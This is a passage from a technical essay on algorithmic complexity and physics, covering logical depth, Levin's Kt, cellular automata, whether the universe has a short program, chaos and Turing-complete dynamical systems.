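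The halting problem gives a better example. List all Turing machines in order, and let the ith bit of a string be 1 if the ith machine halts and 0 if it doesn't. To produce the first n bits, a program needs only n and the number h of the first n machines that halt. It runs all n machines in parallel until h have stopped, then writes 1 for those and 0 for the rest. The program is about 2 log₂ n bits long, apart from a constant and smaller terms, but its running time grows faster than any computable function of n. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives this sequence as a standard example of a "strongly deep" one, meaning that for any computable time limit and any fixed significance level, every sufficiently long initial stretch has a logical depth greater than that limit.

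Bennett's main theorem, the slow growth law, states that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one. The argument is short:

1. Suppose a short program q quickly turns x into y, and y is d-deep with s bits of significance.
2. Take any program p that produces x quickly enough for p followed by q to produce y in fewer than d steps.
3. Because y is deep, the combined program is compressible by s bits.
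4. The text of p can be read off from the combined program, so p is itself compressible by s bits, less the length of q and a constant.
5. This applies to every such p, so x was already deep, with slightly less significance.

A random process can break the rule, but only with low probability. Bennett gives the example of adding a single bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrient. The flask soon holds millions of bacteria, but the depth hardly changes, because copying is quick and the first bacterium was already deep. Without that bacterium, the same culture could appear quickly only by an extremely unlikely accident.

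The law limits how fast depth can grow but doesn't guarantee that it grows. Old rocks contain isotopes that show their age, but a computer could simulate the ageing quickly, so Bennett does not call them deep. Similarly, a billion steps of Rule 254 produce a solid black row, which is not deep either.

In cellular automata, depth is mainly of interest for single states rather than full histories. The full Rule 30 history takes about as long to write out as to compute, so it is shallow for its size. The billionth row has two billion cells, and the known short program for it takes 10¹⁸ updates, so it could be deep. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) restates depth as a difference in bits, Kᵗ(x) − K(x), where Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. For this row, K is at most a few hundred bytes. Suppose t is a hundred billion. If programs that finish within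 that limit can do little better than store the disordered part of the row, Kᵗ is more than a billion bits and the difference is huge. If Rule 30 has a shortcut that a short program can run within the limit, the difference is close to zero.

On the ring with the random start, no single row is deep at any step. Each row has only 1,000 cells, so listing them takes hardly more bits than giving the starting row and running the rule. Even if the ring started from one black cell, its rows would not stay deep for ever. A typical step number near 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes about 1,000 bits to write down, so a program that computes the row from its step number is by then no shorter than one that lists the cells. According to Bennett, closed systems generally lose depth this way when they run for about as long as they take to return to an earlier state. Even if their history was eventful, their current state no longer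 holds evidence of it.

Depth is no easier to calculate than K. In principle, one can prove that a deep object is deep by finding a shorter description of every program that makes it quickly, though this takes exponential effort. Proving that an object is shallow would require proving that some quick program is nearly incompressible, which is impossible in general. Bennett adds that nobody can exhibit a system that provably generates depth greater than a polynomial in the space it uses, as long as it remains unknown whether every problem solvable with polynomial memory can also be solved in polynomial time.

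### Levin's Kt

Leonid Levin combined text and time in a single number. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, define it as

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + ⌈log₂ t⌉ : p outputs x within t steps },

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the billionth row of Rule 30, a simulator of 300 bytes contributes 2,400 bits of text and 60 bits for its 10¹⁸ steps, so Kt is at most about 2,460. The program that stores the row scores about two billion.

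The logarithm makes sense for someone who has to search for the program, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try and so adds as much work as doubling the running time. Trying every program of every length ℓ up to k, for 2^(k−ℓ) steps each, takes on the order of k·2^k steps and finds every object with Kt of at most k. Because each program runs for a limited number of steps, Kt is computable, unlike K. Whether Kt can be computed in time polynomial in the length of x is a longstanding open problem.

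Even a large shortcut barely lowers Kt. If a program could write the billionth row in two billion steps instead of 10¹⁸, the time term would fall from 60 bits to 31. If that program were also 29 bits (about four characters) longer than the simulator, Kt would not improve. Bennett avoids this by keeping depth and significance as two separate numbers, and he considers it an advantage of depth that it sets no arbitrary rate of exchange between them.

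When a measure of complexity includes running time, a system's past and future need not contain equal information about each other. Let K(x | y) be the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. The symmetry of information theorem implies that K(x) − K(x | y), the amount of information y gives about x, equals K(y) − K(y | x) up to a term of order log n for n-bit strings. If x is a starting state and y a later one, each therefore gives about as much information about the other. According to Goldberg and colleagues, Detlef Ronneburger proved in 2004 that the corresponding statement is false for Kt, which includes running time. The intuition comes from cryptography, where running a process forwards can be easy even when finding a start that leads to a given result requires a long search.

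### Definitions of irreducibility that fail

Zwirn and Delahaye tried two other definitions of an irreducible system before settling on their own. In one, the system's states become ever more complex, and in the other, they become ever logically deeper.

Their complexity-based definition calls an automaton irreducible if K(row n) exceeds K(n) by more than some positive constant for every n. It was meant to identify automata whose rows record how many steps have been taken, but the rows of Rule 254 also do this, and they are solid black and trivial to predict. Adjusting the constant won't help, because the bound on histories shows that no rule starting from one black cell can raise K(row n) above K(n) by more than a constant. Under both Rule 30 and Rule 254, row n is 2n + 1 cells wide with a black cell at each end, so n can be recovered from the row and K(row n) cannot fall far below K(n)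 either. The two rules therefore produce equally complex rows, to within a constant.

Depth looks more promising because it takes running time into account. Zwirn and Delahaye first considered requiring every row to be deeper than the one before, but an irreducible automaton might occasionally produce a simple row. They then considered requiring row n to have a depth of at least order n² for infinitely many n. This fails for systems whose output is a single bit, such as the centre column of Rule 30. A short, fast program can print either bit, so no cell is deep, however hard it may be to find the right bit for every n. The problem is that depth allows a different program for each n, so it doesn't test whether a single program could serve as a shortcut for all of them.

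The simplified depth they used, the running time of the shortest program alone, has another flaw. A simulator for Rule 90 might well be a few bits shorter than the faster program that compares binary digits. The simulator would then be the shortest program for many rows, and Rule 90 would count as irreducible despite its shortcut. Bennett's significance parameter fixes this, but even with it a single bit can't be deep.

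With that parameter, depth gives a test that works in one direction. Suppose a shortcut program P handles every n. Joined to the shortest program for n, it produces row n quickly. The shortest program for n is incompressible, so the combination can be compressed by at most about the length of P. If an automaton's rows were deep at a significance that grew without limit, no fixed P could produce every row in less time than its depth. Proving this for Rule 30 would show that it has no such shortcut, but nobody has done so. Shallow rows would not prove that a shortcut exists.

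### Program length against shortcuts

In *Kolmogorov Complexity vs. Computational Irreducibility*, Wiles treats the two ideas as different limits on simplification. A system can have either limit, both, or neither, and two rules with two kinds of starting row are enough to show this.

On the ring of 1,000 randomly coloured cells, we can still jump ahead by powers of 2 under Rule 90, so we can reach step one million in seven passes round the ring, with 7,000 cell updates instead of a billion. Any program for the history must still contain about 1,000 incompressible bits, and a larger ring can make the program arbitrarily long.

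No comparable method is known for Rule 30 on the same ring. The states must eventually repeat, but the period is probably too long for that to help. Wolfram found that on small rings starting from one black cell, the period grows roughly as 2^(0.63n) for n cells. If that trend held for a ring of 1,000 cells, the period would be about 2⁶³⁰ steps.

| | Shortcut to the state at step n | No substantial shortcut known |
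|---|---|---|
| **Short program for the history** | Rule 90 from one black cell | Rule 30 from one black cell |
| **Long program for the history** | Rule 90 on a large ring of randomly coloured cells | Rule 30 on a large ring of randomly coloured cells |

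## Whether the actual universe has a short program

The bound on histories, which limits a program's length to that of the rule, the initial state and the number of steps, covers the actual universe only if four premises are true:

1. A computer can calculate each state of the universe from the one before.
2. The laws it would follow take up little text.
3. The initial state has a short description.
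4. Nothing random happens afterwards.

The number of steps adds very little to the program's length. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or roughly 8 × 10⁶⁰ Planck times (the shortest interval that many physicists expect to have any meaning), and a number that size takes only about 203 bits to write.

### Unprovable statements

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) that no algorithm could generate the universe. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system, with a language for statements about fields and curvature, a list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. If such a system is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem guarantees that some true statements in its language cannot be proved within it. Faizal and colleagues suggest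 that these include physical facts, such as the microscopic states of particular black holes. They also rely on Tarski's theorem, that such a system cannot define truth for its own statements, and on Chaitin's limit on proofs about Kolmogorov complexity. In their view, a complete theory needs an external "truth predicate" that no algorithm can reproduce. Since a simulation would be an algorithm, they conclude that the universe is "definitely not a simulation".

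Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that this confuses proving things about a system with running it. In the Game of Life, no program can decide for every pattern whether it will ever settle down, but a computer can still work out the next generation. Undecidability would prevent a simulation only if computing the universe's next state required answering an undecidable question, and nobody has found a physical process that requires this.

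In Rule 110, any true statement that a particular cell is black at step n can be proved by working out the rows up to step n. Only true statements about an unlimited number of steps, such as the claim that a certain sequence will never appear, can lack proofs, and a simulation doesn't have to determine whether they are true. Faizal and colleagues also cite a theorem from physics, which shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether there is a gap between a material's lowest energy and the next one. That theorem is also about an infinite case, because it applies to infinitely large lattices. A computer can calculate the gap for any finite lattice to any accuracy.

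Faizal and colleagues also misstate Chaitin's theorem when they write that every sentence above a certain complexity is undecidable. If x is a string of a million random digits, the sentence "x = x" is very complex but trivial to prove. The theorem is about statements that a string's complexity is high. A program can print a string without proving anything about its complexity.

Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, welcomed the argument but took the non-algorithmic ingredient to be something like consciousness. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in a *Reply* to Khan's letter, wrote that they meant nothing human. In their account, nature itself "actualizes" non-algorithmic truths, just as it contains solutions to Einstein's equations whether or not anyone writes them down. The reply lists undecidable questions in physics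 but no process that has to decide one to continue, so Redden's objection still applies. Smith and Stocks object that an appeal to non-algorithmic understanding is "closer to theology or poetry" than to physics.

### Continuous quantities

A more serious difficulty is that the laws physicists use describe continuous quantities. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the Universe in Fact Contain Almost No Information?*, points out that the position of a single object takes three real numbers, and that a typical real number has infinitely many digits that follow no rule, so no program can finish printing them. The usual substitute for an exact simulation is a program that can calculate the quantity at any given point to any desired accuracy. π has a short program by this standard, but almost all real numbers have no program at all, because there are more real numbers than programs.

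If the initial state contains such numbers, even a deterministic law can keep producing new information. One such law doubles a number between 0 and 1 at every step and drops the whole-number part. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place to the left. The first digit is 1 if the number is in the upper half of the interval and 0 if it is in the lower half, so recording the half at each step gives the starting number's digits one by one. Starting from 0.101100…, the record is upper, lower, upper, upper, lower, lower. The rule fits on one line, but for almost every starting number, a record of n steps contains about n incompressible bits, as many as n coin tosses.

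Computable laws can also fail to preserve computability. The wave equation describes how sound and light spread. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (2022) gives an initial wave in three dimensions that a computer can calculate to any accuracy, although no computer can calculate its height at the centre at time 2π. The trouble comes from waves that converge on a point. If a spherically symmetric wave starts at rest with height f(r) at distance r from the centre and travels at speed 1, its height at the centre at time t is

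f(t) + t·f′(t).

Finding it requires the slope f′ as well as f. Ripples too small to affect f noticeably can still be steep enough to change its slope, so a computable function can have a slope that no program can compute.

In one dimension the problem disappears. *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) gives d'Alembert's solution for a wave with initial height f and initial velocity g:

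u(x, t) = ½ [ f(x + t) + f(x − t) + ∫ g(y) dy ], with the integral running from x − t to x + t.

It uses only values and an area, which a computer can approximate, though the calculation may be slow. The same paper proves that some smooth initial waves are quick to compute but lead to a height, at one place and time, whose digits no program can compute in polynomial time, unless certain counting problems are much easier than most researchers expect.

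The three-dimensional example is not good evidence that nature does anything uncomputable. It needs arbitrarily fine ripples, arranged to encode the answers to an unsolvable problem. If f has a continuous second derivative, a computer can calculate its slope and therefore the height at the centre. A real instrument also averages over a small region instead of measuring at a single point. But the example does show that a short, familiar equation doesn't automatically satisfy the premise that the laws are computable.

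### How long the known laws are

In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) estimated the length of a program for known physics. The Standard Model, which covers all known particles and forces except gravity, fits on one page together with gravity and some twenty measured constants. Hutter allowed another page to define the symbols and a third for the underlying mathematics of numbers and sets. Turning this into a working program might bring the total to ten pages, or about 20,000 bytes. He guessed that the shortest version might be a tenth of that.

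In bits, the two figures are 160,000 and 16,000. Hutter called them a rule of thumb and listed several gaps. The axioms are probably inconsistent, because physicists have no accepted way to combine the Standard Model with gravity. It is also not clear how to turn the axioms into a program, and the theory does not predict the results of random events. He thought string theory would need about as much text, since its elegant core needs an added description of how the extra dimensions curl up.

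Nielsen, Surlykke and Rugh reached a far smaller number in the 1990s because they asked a different question. In *Seeking inspiration from the Standard Model in order to go beyond it*, they estimated that the Standard Model contains about 200 bits of information that a deeper theory would still have to explain. They counted each constant k, measured with uncertainty Δk, as log₂(k/Δk) bits, so a constant known to one part in a thousand counts as about ten bits. They added a few bits for any constant with a surprising size. For example, one angle in the theory of the strong force could have been anything up to 2π, but experiments show it is below 10⁻⁹, so they added about four bits.

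The 200 bits single out the Standard Model from a list of similar theories. A program would also have to define the list, which requires concepts from quantum theory and general physics that Nielsen and colleagues deliberately left out. Their total also depends on how precisely the constants have been measured. Physicists now know the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, to about one part in six billion, so this constant alone would count as about 33 bits. Better instruments would raise the figure without any change in the laws. If some constant has no formula, the number of bits needed to specify it has no limit, and a finite program can reproduce its effects only to a limited accuracy.

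Even the larger of Hutter's estimates is tiny compared with the universe, whose visible part alone contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If the universe lacks a short program, the length of the known laws is probably not the reason, since the initial state and random events could add far more.

### The whole wavefunction and one branch

Tegmark argued that these contributions might be close to zero. In quantum mechanics, a system's wavefunction assigns a complex number to each configuration the system could have, and it changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation. On the usual textbook account, a measurement makes the wavefunction "collapse" at random to one outcome. Tegmark followed Hugh Everett's 1957 proposal that there is no collapse. All the outcomes then exist in separate branches of a single wavefunction, and the observers in each branch see only their own outcome.

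In Tegmark's example, an experimenter prepares n silver atoms and measures their spins, each equally likely to be up or down. If 1 stands for up and 0 for down, there are 2ⁿ possible strings of results, and a different version of the experimenter ends up with each one. A short program can describe the whole collection of strings, but a program for one version's results must almost always contain about n bits.

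Tegmark used the same reasoning to argue that the universe began in a simple state. Cosmologists usually describe the slight unevenness of the early universe as a random pattern with the same statistical properties everywhere and in all directions. Under the usual assumptions, a single function of distance specifies these statistics completely, but describing any one pattern drawn from them would take an enormous amount of text. Tegmark proposed that the early universe was in something like a vacuum state, which is a superposition of all the patterns. The short description of the statistics would then describe the actual state.

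A perfectly uniform universe would have stayed uniform, just as a perfectly balanced pencil would stay on its tip, but Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out both perfect uniformity and perfect balance. The pencil ends up in a superposition of having fallen in every direction, and gravity likewise amplifies microscopic differences in density until whole planets are in superpositions of different locations. The wavefunction as a whole keeps its original symmetry. Observers don't notice the superposition because of decoherence, in which an object's interactions with its surroundings keep the parts of the superposition from visibly interfering. Even the faint microwave radiation that fills space is enough to fix a bowling ball's position to within a fraction of an atom's width.

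A program for the whole wavefunction therefore needs only the initial wavefunction, the Schrödinger equation for the universe and the time. A small error in the initial wavefunction stays small, because the Schrödinger equation is linear and keeps two wavefunctions exactly as close as they were at the start. In a chaotic classical system, small errors grow exponentially, so predicting further ahead requires more digits of the initial state. The number of digits needed grows in proportion to time, not exponentially as Tegmark writes, because each extra digit reduces the initial error by a constant factor.

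Only the program's text would be short. A general wavefunction for 300 two-valued spins has 2³⁰⁰ entries, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

Tegmark assumed, without trying to prove it, that the initial state was simple. He added that part of the argument holds without this assumption. If the initial state was complex, observers see all of that complexity and more, so the universe still looks more complicated to them than it is.

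### Which information matters

In *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, Ćirković objected that physics deals only with the information that observers find within a branch. Every measurement ever made belongs to one branch, or to a small family of branches that separated recently, and theories of how galaxies form or how entropy grows describe what happens there. In his view, Tegmark shifted from discussing the physical world to discussing an abstract description of it.

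This doesn't invalidate Tegmark's calculation, but what it shows depends on what "the universe" means. The whole wavefunction may have a short program, but a program for only the stars, rocks and people that anyone has observed must also specify their branch, and that specification may be far longer than the rest of the program. Physics alone doesn't determine which meaning to use.

Ćirković also argued that the low-information picture makes testable predictions, some of which look doubtful. He thought it requires that branches never influence one another, and mentioned Rainer Plaga's proposal to look for such influences using isolated ions in electromagnetic traps. But the bound on histories does not depend on this requirement. If a deterministic equation governs the entire wavefunction, a program that follows the equation also reproduces any influence between branches. Ćirković conceded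 much of this, saying that even a nonlinear deterministic equation would probably leave the total information almost unchanged.

Another objection drew on Stephen Hawking's argument that an evaporating black hole destroys the information that fell into it. Ćirković held that any such loss would refute Tegmark. Theoretical work since 2019 has strengthened the case that the information escapes. Even if it is lost, a rule that erases information, such as Rule 0, can still have a short program. The loss would lengthen the program only if something random replaced the lost information.

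### Computing every universe

*A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) extends the idea that a whole can be simpler than one of its parts to the set of all computable universes. It describes a program that runs every possible program. This program spends every second step on the first program in an alphabetical list, every second remaining step on the next, and so on. If our universe is computable, the program eventually computes every moment of it. Most individual universes are incompressible, so a program that computes all of them can be far shorter than one that computes only a typical one.

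Shortening the text this way makes the computation vastly slower. A program of 160,000 bits comes after nearly 2^160,000 shorter ones in the list, so it would receive fewer than one step in every 2^(2^160,000). Schmidhuber said this doesn't matter, because the inhabitants of a universe can't tell how long the computer takes between one of their moments and the next.

A program that produces everything also gives no information about our universe until someone specifies where to look. Hutter made this point with an even simpler program, which writes the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). Every finite string appears somewhere in the output, including any digital record of our universe. But to find the record, one has to know the number whose binary digits are the record, so the directions are as long as the record. For Schmidhuber's program, the directions to our universe are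 a program for our universe. Adding the short program that runs everything makes the total slightly longer than the program for our universe alone.

Hutter therefore proposed judging theories by their total length, including the text needed to locate the observer. Within a single universe, that text is short. About 3 × 10²² stars have existed, so if a program lists them in order of formation, 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Three more select the Earth from the eight planets, and 33 select one person from seven billion. The total is 111 bits, a small addition to a theory that explains much more than one centred on the observer.

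Hutter's calculation leaves out randomness by assuming that the program has already produced the one history in which this Sun and these people appear. According to Arbital, if physics produces every branch, locating the Earth within the multiverse takes a huge number of extra bits, because most branches don't contain it. An address within our branch might take 111 bits, but specifying the branch takes roughly one bit for every random 50–50 event that helped to shape it.

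Schmidhuber also gave a reason to expect a short program for our own universe. If someone types programs at random on a keyboard with three symbols, a particular program of m symbols has a probability of (1/3)ᵐ, so a given history is much more likely to come from a short program than from a long one. This makes a short program probable only if something like random typing selected the universe, and nobody has observed such a process.

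*Law without law* (Müller, 2019) uses a similar probability without assuming that a universe exists. Müller represents an observer's memories and current observations as a string of bits, and postulates that the more compressible a string is given the current one, the more likely it is to come next. He proves that, in the long run, such observers will seem to live in an external world with simple, computable laws. This would explain why laws are short rather than assume it. But these laws are probabilistic, so a record of what an observer sees could still need many random bits.

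### If outcomes are random

Tegmark accepted that his argument fails if collapse is real. The initial state and the laws would then not determine the later wavefunction, and each measurement of a spin with two equally likely outcomes would add one bit to the description. Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed a theory in the 1980s in which wavefunctions collapse spontaneously and at random.

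Random outcomes add less to the program's length when their probabilities are unequal. Schmidhuber noted that a program can use short codes for likely events and long codes for unlikely ones. If one of two outcomes has a probability of 99%, the best code uses about 0.08 bits per measurement on average, so a record of a million results takes about 81,000 bits instead of a million. The physical laws therefore help compress the record even though they don't determine what happens.

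The total would still grow very quickly. In less than a fifth of a millisecond, a quantum random number generator running at a billion bits a second would produce more bits than Hutter's larger estimate for all the laws of physics. Radioactive decay also produces random bits everywhere, without anyone measuring it.

These bits can remain even if the universe is deterministic. In the pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles always have definite positions, which determine the result of every measurement. But the theory reproduces the usual probabilities only if the initial positions look random. The information that collapse would add over time has to be in the initial state instead, as it was for the number that doubled at every step.

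A short program for a single history would require the outcomes to be pseudorandom, like the centre column of Rule 30. Schmidhuber thought this possible, and the physicist Gerard 't Hooft has proposed a version of it. According to *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws* (Wheeler, 2019), 't Hooft thinks that the universe is a deterministic cellular automaton at the smallest scale and that quantum mechanics is an incomplete description of it.

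John Bell's theorem implies that if hidden facts determine every outcome, then either the choice of measurement on one particle can instantly affect a distant one, or the experimenters' choices are not independent of the particles' hidden state. The second option is stranger than the lack of free choice Wheeler describes, which many philosophers can accept, because the choices would also have to match the particles in exactly the right way. Neither option rules out a short program, since a program can use any part of its stored state to compute any other part.

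| Account of measurement | What the program has to produce | Text added by n measurements with equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| No collapse | The whole wavefunction | Almost none |
| No collapse | One observed branch | About n bits |
| Random collapse | The single actual history | About n bits |
| Pilot wave | The single actual history | About n bits, in the initial state |
| Deterministic automaton with a simple start | The single actual history | Almost none |

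Experimental outcomes alone can't settle whether the universe has a short program. Statistical tests can't distinguish true randomness from a good enough pseudorandom sequence, and by Chaitin's theorem no proof can show that a particular long record is incompressible.

### Laws as compressions of data

Some philosophers define laws of nature in terms of program length. According to the algorithmic theory of laws, which Wheeler defends, a law is an algorithm in the best possible compression of all the data about nature. The idea goes back to the physicist Ernst Mach, who described laws as abridged descriptions that save people the trouble of new experience. If the data can't be compressed, the theory implies that there are no laws.

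The philosopher James McAllister argued in 2003 that raw measurements, before scientists remove errors and the effects of disturbances, can't be compressed. One of his examples was Johann Balmer's formula from the 1880s for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. It agreed with the measurements to within one part in 40,000 but did not reproduce them exactly. McAllister found no case in which a scientist had claimed that a law compressed a particular set of data.

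Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe replied in 2005 that scientists compress raw data all the time, with a method called minimum message length. The message first describes a curve and then lists how far each measurement lies from it. Suppose there are 1,000 readings of 16 bits each, 16,000 bits in all, and the curve is never more than two units away from a reading. Each error is one of five numbers, from −2 to 2, and takes about 2.3 bits to record. Even if the curve takes 500 bits to describe, the message is less than a fifth as long as the original list, and the recipient can recover every reading exactly.

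Balmer's formula can be used in the same way, though it saves very little when there are few data. An accuracy of one part in 40,000 amounts to about 15 bits per wavelength, or 61 bits for the four lines of hydrogen in visible light. The formula's constant takes up about 15 of those bits, which leaves room for a formula of about six characters. With dozens of lines, the formula clearly saves more bits than it takes up. McAllister's claim is therefore plausible for some small data sets but wrong in general.

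McAllister answered that the method still lists one number for every measurement, so if the universe contains infinitely much data, the compressed message is also infinite and nothing has been saved. Wheeler replied that the universe may be finite, and cited a 2003 analysis of the cosmic microwave background that favoured a finite space. Later searches have not confirmed that result, but McAllister's objection can be answered even if the universe is infinite. Compression of an endless sequence is measured by its rate, and 2.3 bits per reading is less than 16 however long the readings continue. McAllister also distinguished this "enumerative" compression from the algorithmic kind. The distinction doesn't matter for Kolmogorov complexity, because a program may contain a list.

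His other arguments are weaker. He claimed that raw data pass statistical tests for randomness, but conceded that they fail one of the simplest. In many collections of measurements, the first digit is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time, a pattern called Benford's law. This makes the first digit slightly compressible, from 3.17 bits to 2.88 on average. He also pointed out that some data behave like a random walk, but Wheeler notes that the digits of π do too, and a short program can generate them.

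McAllister's best argument is that disturbances differ from one occasion to the next. No two pendulums are subject to the same friction, draughts and vibrations, so no single rule can reproduce what all of them do. Wheeler answers with Rule 30, a simple rule that produces irregular features which interact differently in different places. The complete history would be compressible even if observers who saw only a small part of it found no way to compress it.

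Wheeler need not concede that data from such a small part would probably be incompressible. A square of a million cells from the first billion rows of the Rule 30 pattern can be described by the program for the pattern plus about 60 bits for the square's position. Observers might never find that program, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on whether anyone finds it. This answer assumes that the disturbances come from a simple rule and a simple initial state, which is what the argument for a short program for the universe was meant to establish.

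A program that uses laws giving only probabilities can still recover all the data if it also stores which outcomes occurred, in the kind of code that Schmidhuber described. Wheeler instead expects such laws to compress data "lossily", meaning that some detail is permanently lost. The laws shorten the record whenever they make some outcomes likelier than others. The remaining 2.3 bits per reading may come from quantum chance, the initial state or an undiscovered rule, and successful compression does not show which.

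## Which physical processes can be computed without following every step

A law can compress the data about nature without saving any time in computing it. For one planet orbiting one star under Newton's law of gravity, it does both. The planet follows the same ellipse again and again, so a calculation of its position can ignore all the completed orbits. It needs only the fraction of the current orbit's time that has passed since the planet was closest to the star, written as an angle M. Kepler's equation,

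M = E − e sin E,

then determines a second angle, E, which fixes the planet's place on the ellipse. The number e measures how elongated the ellipse is, from 0 for a circle towards 1.

No elementary formula solves this equation for E, but repeated substitution does so quickly. Suppose e = 0.5 and the planet has completed 1,000,000.25 orbits. M is then 90°, or 1.571 radians. Starting with E = 1.571 and repeatedly substituting into E = 1.571 + 0.5 sin E gives 2.071, 2.010, 2.023 and 2.021. The planet's distance from the star is 1 − e cos E, or about 1.22, times half the length of the ellipse. The calculation for 1,000,000,000.25 orbits would take almost no more work.

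A longer forecast needs a more precise value for the period. An error of one part in a billion puts the planet a thousandth of an orbit out of place after a million orbits. The error in position grows only in proportion to time, so doubling the length of the forecast requires just one more bit of precision in the period. *The Long-Term Dynamical Evolution of Planetary Systems* (2013) gives the general rule that regular orbits separate from one another as a power of time.

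### Chaos with an exact formula

In a chaotic system, neighbouring states separate exponentially. One of the simplest examples is the doubling map, the number-doubling law from the discussion of continuous quantities. An error of one billionth in the starting number x grows to the size of the whole interval in 30 steps. Yet the state after n steps has an exact formula, 2ⁿx modulo 1 (the fractional part of 2ⁿx).

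If each step doubles x and keeps only the fractional part, the state after n steps is the fractional part of 2ⁿx. When x is a fraction, repeated squaring computes this without following every step. For x = 1/7, a computer needs only the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by 7. With n = 1,000,000 the remainder is 2, so the state is 2/7, and about 20 squarings replace a million doublings. The logistic map with factor 4, which Zwirn and Delahaye offered as a candidate for irreducibility, has a similar formula. If x = sin²φ, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²φ cos²φ = sin²(2φ). Each step doubles the angle, so the state after n steps is sin²(2ⁿφ).

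A formula isn't always a shortcut, though. Applying the doubling map n times deletes the first n binary digits of x, so computing the state means computing the later digits. This is easy for 1/7, whose digits repeat. But the time hierarchy theorem implies that some sequences of 0s and 1s have terms that are slow to compute by any method, and if the digits of x form such a sequence, the formula hardly helps. The map is chaotic in both cases, so chaos doesn't determine whether there is a shortcut.

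### The price of chaos

Chaos increases the amount of initial data needed. Astronomers describe its strength by the Lyapunov time, the time in which a small error grows by a factor of e, about 2.718. For the inner solar system, *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012) gives about 5 million years. In 100 million years, an error grows by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, so an error of one metre becomes larger than the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Keeping the same final accuracy takes log₂(e²⁰), or about 29, extra bits for each coordinate of the starting state.

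Other estimates of the Lyapunov time give different numbers but the same pattern. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) found an average of 4.3 million years and a most common value of 3.7 million across many simulated histories of 5 billion years. *Lyapunov exponents in fundamental models of nonlinear resonance* (2024) reports 5 to 7 million years from numerical experiments. With a Lyapunov time of 3.7 million years, each additional 100 million years of prediction requires about 39 more bits of initial precision; with 7 million, it requires about 21.

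At 29 bits per 100 million years, a forecast for 5 billion years needs about 1,440 extra bits per coordinate. Those bits would take only 180 bytes to store, but nobody could measure a coordinate that precisely. If errors kept growing at this rate, an error of one Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres) would reach the size of the Earth's orbit in roughly half a billion years. Long before then, the forecast would depend on effects that Newton's law leaves out.

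The extra digits also slow the computation. In a step-by-step calculation over time t, both the number of steps and the digits needed for each number grow in proportion to t, so the work grows at least as fast as t². In 1992 Gerald Sussman and Jack Wisdom simulated 100 million years in steps of 7.2 days, about five billion steps. Jacques Laskar had earlier used steps of 500 years, with equations that describe how the orbits slowly change but not where the planets are on them. His calculation needed about 25,000 times fewer steps per simulated year, but the number of steps still grew in proportion to the time simulated.

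### Three bodies

Adding a third body to Kepler's problem usually destroys the repetition that made it easy. Henri Poincaré showed around 1890 that the three-body problem generally lacks the additional conserved quantities needed to solve it like the two-body problem. Some starting states still have a shortcut. In 1772 Joseph-Louis Lagrange found that three bodies can stay at the corners of an equilateral triangle while each follows its own ellipse, so Kepler's equation gives all three positions.

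In 1912, Karl Sundman found another kind of solution, an infinite series that converges to the correct positions at every time, provided the system has some overall rotation. He replaced time with a variable that smooths out collisions between two bodies, then mapped that variable's infinite range to a new variable, σ, that stays between −1 and 1. A power series in σ converges everywhere inside that interval.

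The squeezing makes the series useless for forecasts. Late times correspond to values of σ extremely close to 1, where the powers σ, σ², σ³, ... shrink very slowly. A calculation needs on the order of 1/(1 − σ) terms before the powers become small, and 1 − σ shrinks exponentially as the smoothed time increases. The number of terms therefore grows exponentially, while the number of steps in a direct simulation grows roughly in proportion to time. David Beloriszky estimated in 1930 that matching the accuracy of astronomical observations would take at least 10^8,000,000 terms. An exact solution can be far slower than following every step. Sundman's series is therefore not a shortcut, though the general three-body problem may still have one.

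### Particles that compute

Stronger limits apply to systems that contain a universal computer. In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle moving in a three-dimensional field of forces can simulate any Turing machine. The following year he published a general method for encoding a machine's tape as a point in a square. *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (Cardona, Miranda and colleagues, 2020) explains this method in detail.

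Suppose the tape contains only 0s and 1s. The coordinate y, written in base 3, lists the scanned square and those to its right, using the digit 2 for a 1 and the digit 0 for a 0. The coordinate x lists the squares to the left in the same way, starting with the nearest. If the machine scans a 1, writes a 0 and moves one square right, the point (x, y) moves to (x/3, 3y − 2). Tripling y and subtracting 2 removes its first digit, while dividing x by 3 puts a 0 in front of its digits. Every instruction rewrites a few digits and shifts the rest like this. An extra symbol on the tape records the machine's internal state. Because no coordinate uses the digit 1, gaps separate the regions where different instructions apply, and a smooth motion can join the pieces across them.

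The point enters a certain region if and only if the machine halts, so no program can decide for every starting point whether the point will ever enter that region. Moore concluded that almost any question about the long-run behaviour of such a system is undecidable, even if we know the starting state exactly.

Definitions of a universal system require a procedure that constructs the starting point from the machine and its input alone, because otherwise the starting point could already contain the answer. Cardona and colleagues describe a sequence with 0s before the step at which some machine halts and 1s from that step on. The doubling map deletes the first digit at each step, so a 1 eventually reaches the front if and only if the machine halts. But nobody can write out the whole sequence without already knowing whether the machine halts.

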